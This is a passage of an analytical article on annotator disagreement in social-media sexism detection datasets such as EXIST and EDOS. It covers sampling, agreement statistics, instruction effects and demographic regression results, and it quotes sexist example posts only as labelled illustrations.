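# Annotator disagreement and soft labels in sexism detection on social media

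## Sexism detection and where its labels come from

Sexism detection is the automatic identification of sexist content, mostly in social media posts. It is done by a classifier, a program that takes a post and returns a label (sexist or not sexist) or a probability for each label. Developers build a classifier by collecting posts, asking people to label them, and adjusting a model to match those labels as closely as possible. They then test the model on other posts labelled the same way. The human labels therefore determine both what the classifier learns to call sexist and which of its answers count as correct.

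Annotators often disagree about whether a post is sexist. Many datasets keep only the label with the most votes. Others now keep every annotator's label, so researchers can study the disagreement and train models on it.

*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) lists content moderation, monitoring and research as the uses of sexism classifiers. The organisers of EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks), a yearly competition on English and Spanish posts that began in 2021, want tools that raise alerts or remove posts, and tools that estimate how often sexism appears and in which forms. The labels needed depend on the use. A moderator has to keep or remove each post even when annotators disagree about it, but a researcher estimating how common sexism is can use the share of annotators who called each post sexist, without deciding on each post.

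### From post to label

Sexist posts are rare enough that a random sample would contain few of them. Kirk and colleagues cite estimates that abuse of all kinds may make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of online content. Dataset builders therefore start by searching for words, hashtags or communities where they expect sexism. The resulting collection has a much higher share of sexist and borderline posts than a user would see by scrolling, so any rate of disagreement measured on it applies only to that collection.

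An annotator reads a post and records whether it is sexist, and the annotators who label the same post form its panel. Some researchers want annotators to apply the written rules and set their own beliefs aside, an approach called prescriptive. Others want to know what the annotators themselves think. Researchers may also choose annotators to suit the intended use. For *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (2022), the researchers wanted labels that reflected moderators' everyday judgement, so seven of their eight annotators were experienced moderators.

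Aggregation is any rule that turns several votes into one label or one distribution. Researchers at GESIS, a German social science institute, gathered at least five votes per tweet for a collection of 10,000 tweets, some beginning "call me sexist, but…". They labelled a tweet sexist only when a majority of three agreed. In a German-language task from OFAI, the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, annotators graded each text from 0 (no sexism) to 4 (extreme). The guidelines defined sexism but left its strength to personal judgement. The organisers then used different rules to derive several target labels from the same grades. One rule counts every grade above 0 as a vote for "sexist" and takes the majority.

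### What the datasets mean by sexism

In *Overview of EXIST 2023*, Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2023) start from the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of sexism as "prejudice, stereotyping, or discrimination, typically against women, on the basis of sex". They then divide sexism into two types. Hostile sexism is openly negative: one tweet in their guidelines reads "women cannot drive, call me sexist or whatever but it is true". Benevolent sexism sounds kind but is patronising, as in the advice to treat women "like a fragile glass". The distinction comes from social psychology, where a 2001 article by Peter Glick and Susan Fiske presented the two attitudes as complementary justifications for gender inequality (cited in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, 2026, which describes one competing system).

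Misogyny is narrower than sexism. Kirk and colleagues reserve the word for expressions of hate towards women, giving "I hate women" as an example. The EXIST guidelines likewise describe misogyny as a radical, hate-driven form of sexism. The remark about fragile glass would fall outside the scope of a detector built only for misogyny.

The datasets differ more sharply on posts that talk about sexism. Kirk and colleagues define sexist content as explicit or implicit abuse directed at women because of their gender, alone or in combination with another identity such as being Black or Muslim. They count it as an error when a classifier flags a woman's complaint about sexist treatment. In EXIST, the answer is "yes" if a post is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour, so "21st century and we are still earning 25% less than men" is a "yes". Tahaei and Bergler (2024)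 point out in *Analysis of Annotator Demographics in Sexism Detection* that a report of sexism may provoke quite different reactions from a sexist message. A model trained on EXIST's yes-or-no answers and used to delete sexist posts would also delete complaints about sexism, unless it also used the answers to EXIST's separate question about the author's intention.

### The EXIST 2023 tweets

Most research on disagreement about sexism in English and Spanish has used the tweet collection that Plaza and colleagues built for the 2023 edition. The organisers began with more than 400 expressions that belittle women as seed terms. They took these from earlier research, Twitter accounts and hashtags that report sexism, the Everyday Sexism Project (a website that collects women's experiences) and feminist dictionaries. They added expressions that occur less often in sexist contexts, so that the sample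 would not consist only of tweets likely to be sexist. Between September 2021 and September 2022 they downloaded over eight million tweets, then dropped the seeds that had yielded fewer than 60 tweets, which left 183 seeds for Spanish and 163 for English.

They drew about 20 tweets per seed at random for training, three for development (tuning a model before the final test) and six for testing, with each set from a different period. They allowed one tweet per author and removed tweets of fewer than five words.

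| Partition | Period | Spanish | English | Total | Annotators | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Sept 2021 – Feb 2022 | 3,660 | 3,260 | 6,920 | 725 | 45 |
| Development | May 2022 | 549 | 489 | 1,038 | 113 | 23 |
| Test | Aug – Sept 2022 | 1,098 | 978 | 2,076 | 227 | 28 |
| All | | 5,307 | 4,727 | 10,034 | 1,065 | |

*Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) misprints the English total as 7,727. The three English partitions sum to 4,727, the figure needed to reach the overall total of 10,034.

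Six annotators labelled each tweet, one woman and one man from each of three age bands (18–22, 23–45 and 46 or over). The organisers recruited them through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform that lets researchers select participants by personal characteristics. The youngest band spans five years and the middle one 23, so "age" in this dataset mostly separates people of student age from two broad groups of people over 22.

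Each annotator received 60 tweets and guidelines written by two experts in gender issues. For every tweet they answered up to three questions:

1. Is the tweet sexist in any form, or does it describe or criticise sexism? (Yes or no.)
2. What did the author intend? The answer is *direct* if the message is itself sexist, *reported* if it relates a sexist event that a woman suffered, and *judgemental* if it describes sexism in order to condemn it.
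3. What type of sexism is it? The options are ideological (discrediting feminism or denying inequality), stereotyping and dominance, objectification, sexual violence, and misogyny and non-sexual violence. An annotator may choose several.

Annotators saw the second and third questions only if they had answered yes to the first. An annotator who answered no therefore gave no opinion on what the tweet's author meant.

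The organisers also checked the quality of the work by timing the annotators, looking for outliers, and inserting attention checks and items with known answers. Using items with known answers is slightly at odds with the dataset's aim of preserving disagreement, because it requires assuming that some posts have a right answer and could in principle screen out sincere dissenters. The assumption seems safe enough for clear-cut posts. Plaza and colleagues do not report how many people the checks excluded.

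Besides gender and age, the data include each annotator's country, ethnicity and level of education. Tahaei and Bergler list five education levels, from less than a high school diploma to a doctorate, and ethnic categories such as Black or African American, Hispanic or Latino, White or Caucasian, and Asian. The organisers did not balance the panels on any of these three traits. Three women and three men labelled every tweet, but the number of Mexicans and Spaniards, for example, depended on who happened to take part, and the two groups may have read different tweets.

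The 2025 edition reused the tweets. According to the EXIST website, the 2026 edition dropped them and used memes and videos with added sensor recordings, and it received 1,306 submissions from 122 teams.

### Smaller panels and expert decisions

The EXIST organisers added TikTok videos to the competition in 2025. Video is slower and harder to label, so they used eight students instead of crowd workers. They trained the students over several sessions and put them in pairs of one woman and one man. Two annotators labelled each of the 3,198 videos, and a member of the research team made the final decision when they disagreed. Gender is the only personal trait on record for these annotators.

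The training probably makes the individual votes more careful, but it also leaves much less to learn about disagreement. When the two students labeling a video disagree, their votes don't show whether most people would side with one of them or split evenly. With eight annotators in all, a difference between the women and the men might equally be due to a few particular students.

Kirk and colleagues went further towards a single label for each comment in their dataset, EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), which they built for SemEval, a long-running series of competitions in language processing. It contains 20,000 English comments, half from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. For each platform they combined six sampling methods instead of relying on a keyword search alone. One method picked 1,000 comments that received strongly conflicting scores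 from both Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier, and a sexism classifier they had trained. About 24% of the dataset is sexist, compared with 44% of the EXIST training tweets with a clear majority, though EXIST defines sexism more widely.

All 19 EDOS annotators identified as women, a choice Kirk and colleagues made to reduce implicit bias and to involve the people whom sexism harms most. Each had passed a screening test of 200 comments, and the instructions were prescriptive. Three annotators labelled every comment, and their answer on whether it was sexist stood only if all three agreed. Otherwise, the comment went to an expert team of two women who were among the paper's authors and two of the most experienced annotators. For the finer categories of sexism, a 2–1 majority was enough, and the experts decided only when no two annotators agreed.

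When the annotators split on a post, its EDOS label is an expert ruling under a written policy, and the experts could overrule two annotators out of three. This design is reasonable for a platform that wants to apply its rules consistently, but the labels poorly reflect how readers in general see a post. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people may legitimately draw the line elsewhere. They published the individual votes with annotator identifiers, so others can study the disagreement.

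### One post, three kinds of label

Suppose that an EXIST panel votes on a tweet as follows.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 18–22 | sexist | sexist |
| 23–45 | sexist | not sexist |
| 46+ | not sexist | sexist |

The majority label is the label that most of the panel chose, here "sexist". Researchers also call it the hard label, or the gold label when they treat it as the truth. EXIST requires at least four of the six votes, so a tweet that splits 3–3 has no majority label and is excluded from any scoring that uses majority labels.

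The soft label is the share of the panel that chose each answer, here 4/6 sexist and 2/6 not sexist. Unlike the majority label, it distinguishes this tweet from one that all six annotators called sexist. It does not record who dissented, so it would be the same if the two "not sexist" votes had come from the two youngest annotators.

Per-annotator labels are the six individual votes, each linked to the person who cast it. The other two kinds of label can be computed from these votes, but neither contains enough information to recover them. The EXIST training set contains 41,520 such votes.

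### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is a misleading measure, because two people who answered at random would still agree about half the time on a yes-or-no question. Researchers therefore use coefficients that subtract the agreement expected by chance. The usual one for panels of fixed size is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the proportion of annotator pairs who gave the same answer, averaged over all posts. Pₑ is the proportion expected if annotators answered at random, with each answer keeping its overall frequency. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

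Six annotators form 15 pairs. On the tweet above, the four who said "sexist" make six agreeing pairs and the two who said "not sexist" make one, so agreement is 7/15, or 0.47. With the two answers about equally common, chance would give 0.5. A 4–2 majority therefore produces slightly less agreement than chance would, and a dataset needs many unanimous or 5–1 posts to reach a high kappa.

*Demographic Features for Annotation-Aware Classification* (Tahaei and Bergler, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.37 for the EXIST tweets. If chance agreement is about 0.5, two annotators from the same panel agreed roughly 68% of the time. For the EXIST memes, which also had six annotators each, *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.282 for whether a meme is sexist and about 0.19 for the author's intention. The lowest value, 0.103, is for misogyny and non-sexual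 violence, which one might have expected to be the easiest category to recognise. Part of the reason may be that when annotators rarely choose a category, chance agreement on its absence is already high, so a few stray votes pull kappa down.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle missing votes and panels of different sizes, and on an ordered scale such as OFAI's, it can count a disagreement between 3 and 4 as smaller than one between 0 and 4. For complete yes-or-no votes on thousands of posts, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost equal.

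Tahaei and Bergler also compared each annotator's labels with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two sets of labels. Many annotators scored between 0.45 and 0.75, with a long tail of lower scores. These scores are somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. A low score could mean that the annotator clicked carelessly, or that they read the tweets attentively and interpreted them differently.

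## Why people disagree about whether a post is sexist

Two annotators may label the same post differently because they understand its words or the question differently. One may need stronger evidence before calling anything sexist, they may hold different views about women, or one may not be paying attention. Researchers can't identify the cause from the labels alone, so they need other evidence, such as the thread around the post, labels collected under different instructions, a questionnaire or a second answer from the same person.

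### Wording and missing context

EDOS annotators saw each comment without the thread it came from. After the competition, two members of the EDOS team reread 100 test comments that the ten best systems had all misclassified. Kirk and colleagues report that the systems were wrong on 76 of these and the human labels were wrong on 24. They considered 9 of the 24 grey areas, where more context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines could justify another label. The rate of labelling errors in the whole dataset is probably lower, because the reread comments were unusually hard.

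Annotators had particular trouble with criticism of one woman. Kirk and colleagues treat "This woman is just stupid" as an insult to an individual, which their guidelines do not count as sexist. Without the thread, a reader often can't tell whether the writer is angry with one person or using her as an example of what women are like. Annotators then judge from their own experience of online sexism or their knowledge of the forum. One could measure this effect by showing a second panel the same comments with their threads and checking whether its members disagree less.

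Some kinds of sexism also leave more to interpretation than others. Every sexist comment in EDOS has a final label that places it in one of eleven types. In *Explaining Matters*, Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025) used the published EDOS votes to count, for each type, how often the three original annotators had all chosen the same label and how often they had chosen three different ones.

| Final type | All three the same | All three different | Comments |
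|---|---|---|---|
| Backhanded gendered compliments | 0% | 79.1% | 91 |
| Immutable gender differences and stereotypes | 6.8% | 62.1% | 596 |
| Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice | 2.9% | 57.4% | 68 |
| Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 8.4% | 50.5% | 107 |
| Supporting systemic discrimination | 9.8% | 50.0% | 368 |
| Threats of harm | 16.2% | 43.7% | 80 |
| Dehumanising attacks and sexual objectification | 13.9% | 40.2% | 286 |
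| Incitement and encouragement of harm | 19.8% | 39.1% | 363 |
| Aggressive and emotive attacks | 16.5% | 33.6% | 961 |
| Descriptive attacks | 17.9% | 32.1% | 1,024 |
| Casual use of slurs, profanities and insults | 28.9% | 21.5% | 910 |

In the remaining cases two of the three agreed. (The published shares for dehumanising attacks add up to only 95%, so one of them must be slightly off.)

Annotators agreed most on slurs, where a particular word makes the sexism obvious, and least on compliments that belittle, such as "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished", where the sexism is implied and a reader may miss or reject the implication.

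These figures combine disagreement about whether a comment is sexist with disagreement about its type. For example, few readers would find "I'll kill any women that talks back to me" harmless, yet annotators gave three different answers for 44% of the comments finally labelled as threats. Many of them were probably choosing between a threat, incitement and an aggressive attack. With backhanded compliments, some annotators more likely saw no sexism at all. Because experts settled the three-way splits, the final type can also reflect something the experts recognised and most annotators did not.

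### What the question asks

EXIST's "yes" label also covers posts that report or criticise sexism, which some annotators may find unnatural. Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues (2020) argue for the opposite rule in *Reported Sexist Acts are Not Sexist*. The paper's full title begins with an example of such a report, in which a woman repeats a man's remark asking who would look after her children while she was at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They built a French dataset that separates sexist messages from women's accounts of sexism they have experienced, because moderators should treat the two differently.

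Suppose an EXIST panel splits 3–3 on that report. All six annotators might think the remark was sexist and the woman was right to complain. The three who answered "yes" followed the guidelines, and the other three answered the question Chiril and colleagues would have asked. The soft label would be the same as for a joke that half the panel found offensive.

In EXIST, annotators who said "yes" then answered a second question about the author's intention. If most of them chose "reported" or "judgemental", the split is more likely to be about the meaning of "yes" than about sexism. This check is only partial, because annotators who said "no" never saw the second question.

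Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the question more directly by changing it in a hate speech experiment. Their paper, *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, contrasts prescriptive instructions with descriptive ones, which ask annotators for their own view. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and randomly assigned them to three groups of ten women and ten men. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The experiment used only contested tweets, on which three earlier annotators had split 2–1.

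| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group, which received only a short definition, agreed about as little as the people who gave their personal opinion, and members of each group mostly disagreed among themselves about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with only brief instructions fall back on their own views. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, even on tweets chosen because people had disagreed about them.

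The experiment also gives a rough limit on how much disagreement carelessness can explain. Workers were assigned at random, so each group should have contained a similar number of careless workers. Only about 6% of pairs of votes conflicted in the prescriptive group. Carelessness can therefore explain only a small part of the 26% in the descriptive group, unless the long guidelines made people more careful or put careless workers off. The prescriptive group was told to disregard their own feelings, so their high agreement does not mean that the guidelines changed anyone's mind.

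### Where annotators draw the line

Two people can rank posts in the same order, from harmless to very sexist, and still disagree about the ones in the middle because they set different thresholds for calling a post sexist. In that case, the stricter annotator will also flag nearly all the posts that the more lenient one flags. If they instead differ on what makes a post sexist, each will flag posts that the other does not.

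Chulvi, Fontanella and colleagues (2023), in *Social or Individual Disagreement?*, estimated such thresholds for 76 first-year psychology students. The students labelled 210 Spanish jokes from Twitter, all of which earlier annotators had judged to be prejudiced against women. A typical one imagines a female Socrates whose only certainty is that she has no idea how to dress. The method, item response theory, comes from the design of exams. For a yes-or-no label, the model is:

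Pr(annotator *k* calls joke *i* sexist) = Φ(λₖθᵢ − γₖ)

Here θᵢ is the joke's position on a shared scale of how recognisably sexist it is, and γₖ is the annotator's threshold. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the result into a probability. The term λₖ describes how closely the annotator's answers follow the shared scale. A strict and a lenient annotator who both read carefully have similar values of λ but different values of γ. Someone who clicks at random has a λ near 0, because their answers don't depend on the joke.

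Chulvi and colleagues call a high threshold a "Sexism Recognition Shortcoming", though they interpret it as an opinion rather than a lack of skill. The students also recorded whether each text contained humour and rated how offensive it was from 0 to 3. Those with high thresholds included a group of 17 who scored low on a questionnaire about hostility to feminism. They were more likely than other students to call the texts humorous and rated them the least offensive. Their disagreement with other students about sexism seems to have been partly about whether a joke can do harm.

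Chulvi and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa, because about 81% of the votes were "sexist" and kappa falls when one answer is that common. Pairs of students agreed 74% of the time, which gives an AC1 of 0.63. Fleiss' kappa on the same votes would be only about 0.13. A low kappa is therefore weak evidence of real disagreement when most votes are the same.

They then drew random groups of 3 to 45 students, 10,000 times for each size, and calculated AC1 for each group. AC1 varied widely among small groups. The variation shrank as the groups grew, levelling off at about 12 students. In a second simulation, groups of 10 to 12 usually gave a fair representation of four types of student, which the researchers had defined by attitude and threshold.

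Chulvi and colleagues found that adding annotators did not increase disagreement, and they take this as evidence that disagreement comes from a limited number of social positions rather than individual quirks. But I would not expect more annotators to increase disagreement even if each of the 76 students had a different idea of sexism, because average agreement in a random group estimates average agreement in the whole pool, whatever the group's size.

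The figure of 12 is better understood as the panel size at which the estimate becomes reasonably stable for this pool of students and this set of jokes. EXIST uses panels of six, half that size.

### Attitudes towards women and authority

Chulvi and colleagues measured hostility to feminism by having students rate six statements, such as "Women are easily offended", from 1 to 7. Students who agreed more with these statements tended to have higher thresholds for calling a joke sexist, but the correlation was only 0.234, so attitude accounted for about 5% of the variation in thresholds. The twelve students with the highest hostility scores agreed with one another less about the jokes (AC1 of 0.60) than the twelve with the lowest (0.78).

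The most detailed study of attitudes is by Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*. They collected new labels for 1,600 posts, 1,200 from EDOS and 400 from a dataset of online misogyny. Their annotators were 43 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK, 19 women and 24 men, who read the relevant parts of the original guidelines. Each post received up to 23 labels, for a total of about 29,000. The workers also completed three questionnaires:

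- Right-wing authoritarianism: six statements about obedience, tradition and punishment.
- Social dominance orientation: four statements about whether some groups should rank above others.
- Hostile neosexism: the six statements that Chulvi and colleagues had used.

Jiang and colleagues then fitted a mixed-effects regression to predict each label from the annotator's gender and questionnaire scores. The model includes a separate baseline for each annotator, so that hundreds of labels from one person are not treated as independent evidence. A positive coefficient means more "sexist" labels than in the reference group, which is women for gender and people with moderate scores for each questionnaire.

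| Annotator group | Coefficient | Standard error | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.032 | 0.073 |
| Authoritarianism: low | −0.31 | 1.11 | 0.783 | 0.951 |
| Authoritarianism: high | 2.61 | 0.96 | 0.006 | 0.039 |
| Authoritarianism: very high | 0.73 | 1.21 | 0.548 | 0.822 |
| Social dominance: low | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.937 | 0.951 |
| Social dominance: high | −1.71 | 0.69 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
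| Hostile neosexism: low | 0.07 | 1.09 | 0.952 | 0.951 |
| Hostile neosexism: high | −1.54 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

Some comparisons will look significant by chance, so the adjusted values account for how many were made. Three effects remain significant after adjustment. Workers with high authoritarianism scores used the label "sexist" more often, and workers with high scores for social dominance or hostile neosexism used it less often. Men gave more "sexist" labels than women, but this difference is not significant after adjustment.

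Jiang and colleagues suggest that people high in social dominance or neosexism are lenient because the posts match their own beliefs. They link authoritarianism to benevolent sexism, which might make people quick to object to rude remarks about women. Both explanations are plausible, but the estimates behind them are imprecise. If the coefficients are log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, high authoritarianism multiplies the odds of a "sexist" label by about 14, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to almost 90. The effect is much smaller and not significant among workers with *very* high scores, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot yet explain. For questions about attitudes, the sample size is the number of people, about 40, regardless of how many labels each person gave.

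Low agreement among the workers is a more serious problem. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02, barely above chance. For yes-or-no votes, alpha is roughly the share of the variation in votes that comes from differences between posts, so knowing which post a worker was reading barely helped predict the vote. The majority labels matched the original ones on 70.8% of the 1,600 posts. Labelling every post "not sexist" would have matched 78.4%, because 1,254 posts originally had that label.

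Differences of viewpoint could lower alpha considerably, but probably not this far, because people with opposing politics should still agree that some posts are harmless and others vile. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, workers from the same site and country reached a kappa of 0.78 on tweets selected for being contested, once they had detailed guidelines. Some workers may also have filled in the questionnaires carelessly. In one annotator profile that Jiang and colleagues print as an example, the worker strongly agrees both that it is great when young people defy authority and that everyone should follow the country's leaders in unity. A single profile does not show how common such answers were, but Jiang and colleagues warn that Mechanical Turk workers may give unreliable personal information.

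Random clicking usually hides a link between attitudes and labels rather than creates one, which counts in favour of the three surviving effects. But in so small a group, a few workers who clicked "sexist" nearly always or hardly ever could produce large coefficients. An earlier pilot by the same team, *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* (Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), does not support the findings either. In it, 41 workers relabelled 400 EDOS comments, with an alpha of 0.11. The pilot found no significant link between attitudes and labels, and the correlation for social dominance was positive (0.42, p = 0.14), the opposite direction to the later result. Attitudes probably influence what people call sexist, but these two studies leave the size of the effect uncertain, and for social dominance even its direction.

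### Telling error from opinion

Whether a dissenting vote is an error depends partly on the instructions. Röttger and colleagues point out that under prescriptive instructions, a split means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Under descriptive instructions, a split may be a real difference of belief or a mistake, and researchers cannot tell which from a coefficient such as kappa. Checking the annotators themselves can help distinguish the two.

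One check is to include test items with clear answers, which exist even for contested subjects. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that experts can disagree about borderline cases under criminal law, while other messages are plainly hateful or plainly harmless. The test needs both clearly sexist and clearly non-sexist items, because annotators who call everything sexist would do well on sexist items alone. Before hiring their trained annotators, Kirk and colleagues gave 200 comments with known labels to 176 crowd workers, with seven workers labelling each comment. The majority label was correct for 96% of the sexist comments but only 4% of the others, so the crowd had called almost everything sexist.

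Even so, we can't tell from the result why they failed. They may have clicked without reading, assumed that a task about sexism contained only sexist comments, or defined sexism much more broadly than the guidelines did. Kirk and colleagues had made the set challenging so that it would test whether people could apply the guidelines. To detect inattention, a researcher needs items so easy that anyone who reads them and answers sincerely will get them right, whatever their view of sexism.

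Another check is to show annotators the same post twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer. Suppose an annotator has a settled opinion but accidentally gives the opposite answer with probability *e*. The two answers will then differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), which is 18% if *e* is 10%. Two annotators who share an opinion and an error rate would also disagree 18% of the time. Therefore, only disagreement above the rate at which annotators contradict themselves points to lasting differences between them.

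Two members of a panel disagree on about 32% of the EXIST tweets. If annotators contradicted themselves on 10% of repeated tweets, most of that disagreement would reflect differences between people, but if they did so on 30%, hardly any of it would. The studies of sexism labels discussed above do not report how often annotators contradict themselves. The papers by Jiang and colleagues and by Abercrombie and colleagues each have a section headed "Intra-Annotator Agreement", the usual term for one person's consistency, but the numbers in those sections measure agreement between different people.

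Repeating posts over a longer period can also reveal drift in how annotators label, as they get tired, grow used to offensive language or learn the rules better. The EDOS annotators worked in fortnightly batches over two months, while the team revised the guidelines in response to their feedback. If a comment from the first batch had been repeated in the last, the annotator might have labelled it differently because either their judgement or the guidelines had changed.

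Annotators can be consistent and still misunderstand the guidelines. Someone who believes that posts reporting sexism should be labeled "no" will label them that way every time and will pass any attention check that doesn't include such posts. Researchers would have to ask for a reason along with the label to find out whether that person has misread the EXIST guidelines or rejects them.

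## How labels differ by gender, age and country

Researchers compare how often women and men, or Italians and Poles, label posts "sexist". The comparison is fair only if both groups judged the same posts. In EXIST, women and men judged the same posts, as did the three age bands, but residents of different countries mostly did not.

### Who judged the same tweets

The EXIST training set is divided into blocks of about 57 tweets, and a different panel of six people labelled each block. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* that 348 people in 58 panels labelled the English tweets, and 390 people in 65 panels labelled the Spanish tweets. Only 13 people labelled tweets in both languages.

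Because each panel is balanced by gender and age, women as a group judged the same tweets as men, and the youngest annotators judged the same tweets as the oldest. If their average rates differ by more than chance allows, the difference must come from the annotators. The design also gives each cohort (annotators who share a demographic profile, such as women aged 18 to 22) one member on every panel. A single annotator can't represent a whole cohort, but the cohort's average over 123 panels is fairly stable.

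Country is not balanced in this way. Some panels include both a Pole and an Italian, so researchers can compare their answers on the same tweets, but many include only one or neither. Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025) also point out in *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* that some countries have very few annotators.

The rate for a country reflects its residents' judgement, the tweets they happened to get and the language of those tweets, often a foreign one. If the organisers assigned tweets at random, differences between batches should even out for a country whose residents were on many panels. Differences between languages do not even out, because residents of a given country tended to label one language or the other. The English and Spanish sets also contain different tweets, which the organisers found with different search terms. Mohammadi,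 Shahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed most of the same annotators in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*. Of those who labelled Spanish tweets, 64% were from Spanish-speaking countries, but only 24% of those who labelled English tweets were from English-speaking ones.

### The raw rates

Tahaei and Bergler calculated how often different groups of EXIST annotators answered "sexist".

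| Group | Share of votes for "sexist" |
|---|---|
| Residents of Poland | 39% |
| Residents of the United States | 50% |
| Residents of Italy | 51% |
| People labelling English tweets | 41% |
| People labelling Spanish tweets | 49% |
| Black or African American annotators | 41% |
| Multiracial annotators | 54% |

For most traits, the highest and lowest groups were about 10 percentage points apart. The three countries are among the nine that, according to the paper, had more than 1,000 annotators each. That figure must refer to annotations (individual votes), because the whole training set had only 725 annotators.

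The country rates are uncertain because a thousand votes come from only about 18 people, and individual annotators differ a great deal. Among those labelling English tweets, the share of "sexist" answers ranged from 10.5% to 93%. If they had all applied the same standard and differed only in the tweets they received, nearly everyone would have fallen between about 22% and 61%. The statistics in Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) imply a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points between individuals.

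With that much variation, the average of 18 people has a standard error of nearly 4 points. Even if views did not differ between countries, nine groups of 18 would typically show a gap of about 11 points between the highest and lowest averages, and the gap between Poland and Italy is 12. Averages for countries with more annotators would vary less, so the gap may be partly real, but the percentages alone are not enough to conclude that Italians have a broader idea of sexism than Poles.

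The rate for multiracial annotators is probably based on even fewer people. Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) removed every ethnic group that made up less than 2% of the annotators, and multiracial annotators do not appear in their results, which suggests there were fewer than 15 of them.

The eight-point gap between the languages is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is based on hundreds of people and thousands of tweets. Its cause is less clear. The Spanish sample may contain more sexism because the search terms differed. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that Spanish may make bias more explicit because it marks gender on nouns and adjectives, and that annotators may miss nuances in a language not spoken where they live. Separating these explanations would require the same posts in both languages, for example through careful translation, and annotators fluent in each.

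### Separating the annotator from the tweet

Statistical models can make better use of the panels by comparing each annotator with the five others who read the same tweets. The 2025 paper by Mohammadi and colleagues does this with a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = xⱼβ + uᵢ + vⱼ + w

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that annotator *j* calls tweet *i* sexist. The term xⱼβ adds up the fixed effects of the annotator's gender, age band, ethnicity, education and region. The other three terms are random effects that raise or lower the odds of a sexist label: uᵢ for each tweet, vⱼ for each annotator whatever their demographic profile, and w for the language.

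The researchers first removed 69 annotators with rare traits, and then most demographic combinations that only one person represented. They grouped 45 countries into a few regions, of which only Europe, America and Africa appear in the results. America includes both continents, so Mexicans and US residents share one coefficient. Poland and Italy both count as Europe, so the model cannot estimate the gap between them, which is the widest country gap that Tahaei and Bergler mention.

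For comparison, the researchers fitted a "flat" model with no random effects, which treats each vote as if it came from a different person reading a different tweet. Coefficients are relative to white men aged 18 to 22 who live in Europe and have a bachelor's degree.

| Trait | Flat model | Mixed model | Odds ratio (mixed) | p (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.020 | 0.055 | 1.06 | 0.1 or more |
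| Aged 23–45 | 0.206 | 0.027 | 1.03 | 0.1 or more |
| Aged 46 or over | −0.089 | 0.111 | 1.12 | 0.1 or more |
| Black | 0.214 | 1.704 | 5.50 | no asterisk |
| Latino | −0.237 | −0.770 | 0.46 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| High school only | −0.255 | −0.465 | 0.63 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Master's degree | −0.506 | 0.048 | 1.05 | 0.1 or more |
| Lives in Africa | −0.732 | −2.865 | 0.06 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Lives in America | 0.178 | 0.370 | 1.45 | 0.1 or more |

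In the flat model, all nine coefficients are significant at p < 0.001. Most of these effects disappear once the model allows for differences between annotators and between tweets, including the clear negative effect of a master's degree. Gender and age have no significant effect in this second model, and the estimates for both are close to zero.

The remaining effects are for ethnicity, region and education. Two have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, which is weak evidence in a table of nine coefficients.

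### Black annotators and annotators in Africa

The two largest coefficients in the mixed model are for being Black and for living in Africa. They need to be read together because all 35 Black annotators in the analysis lived in Africa, while only five white annotators did, according to the table of annotator profiles in the appendix. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that Black annotators are more likely to call a tweet sexist (odds ratio 5.50) and that annotators living in Africa are much less likely to (odds ratio 0.06).

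The coefficient for Africa therefore compares those five people with white Europeans. The coefficient for being Black compares the 35 with the five. If the five white annotators in Africa happened to be unusually reluctant to call tweets sexist, the model would show a strongly negative effect of living in Africa and, to compensate, a strongly positive effect of being Black. No Black annotator in the data has one coefficient without the other, so only their sum describes these 35 people:

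1.704 − 2.865 = −1.161

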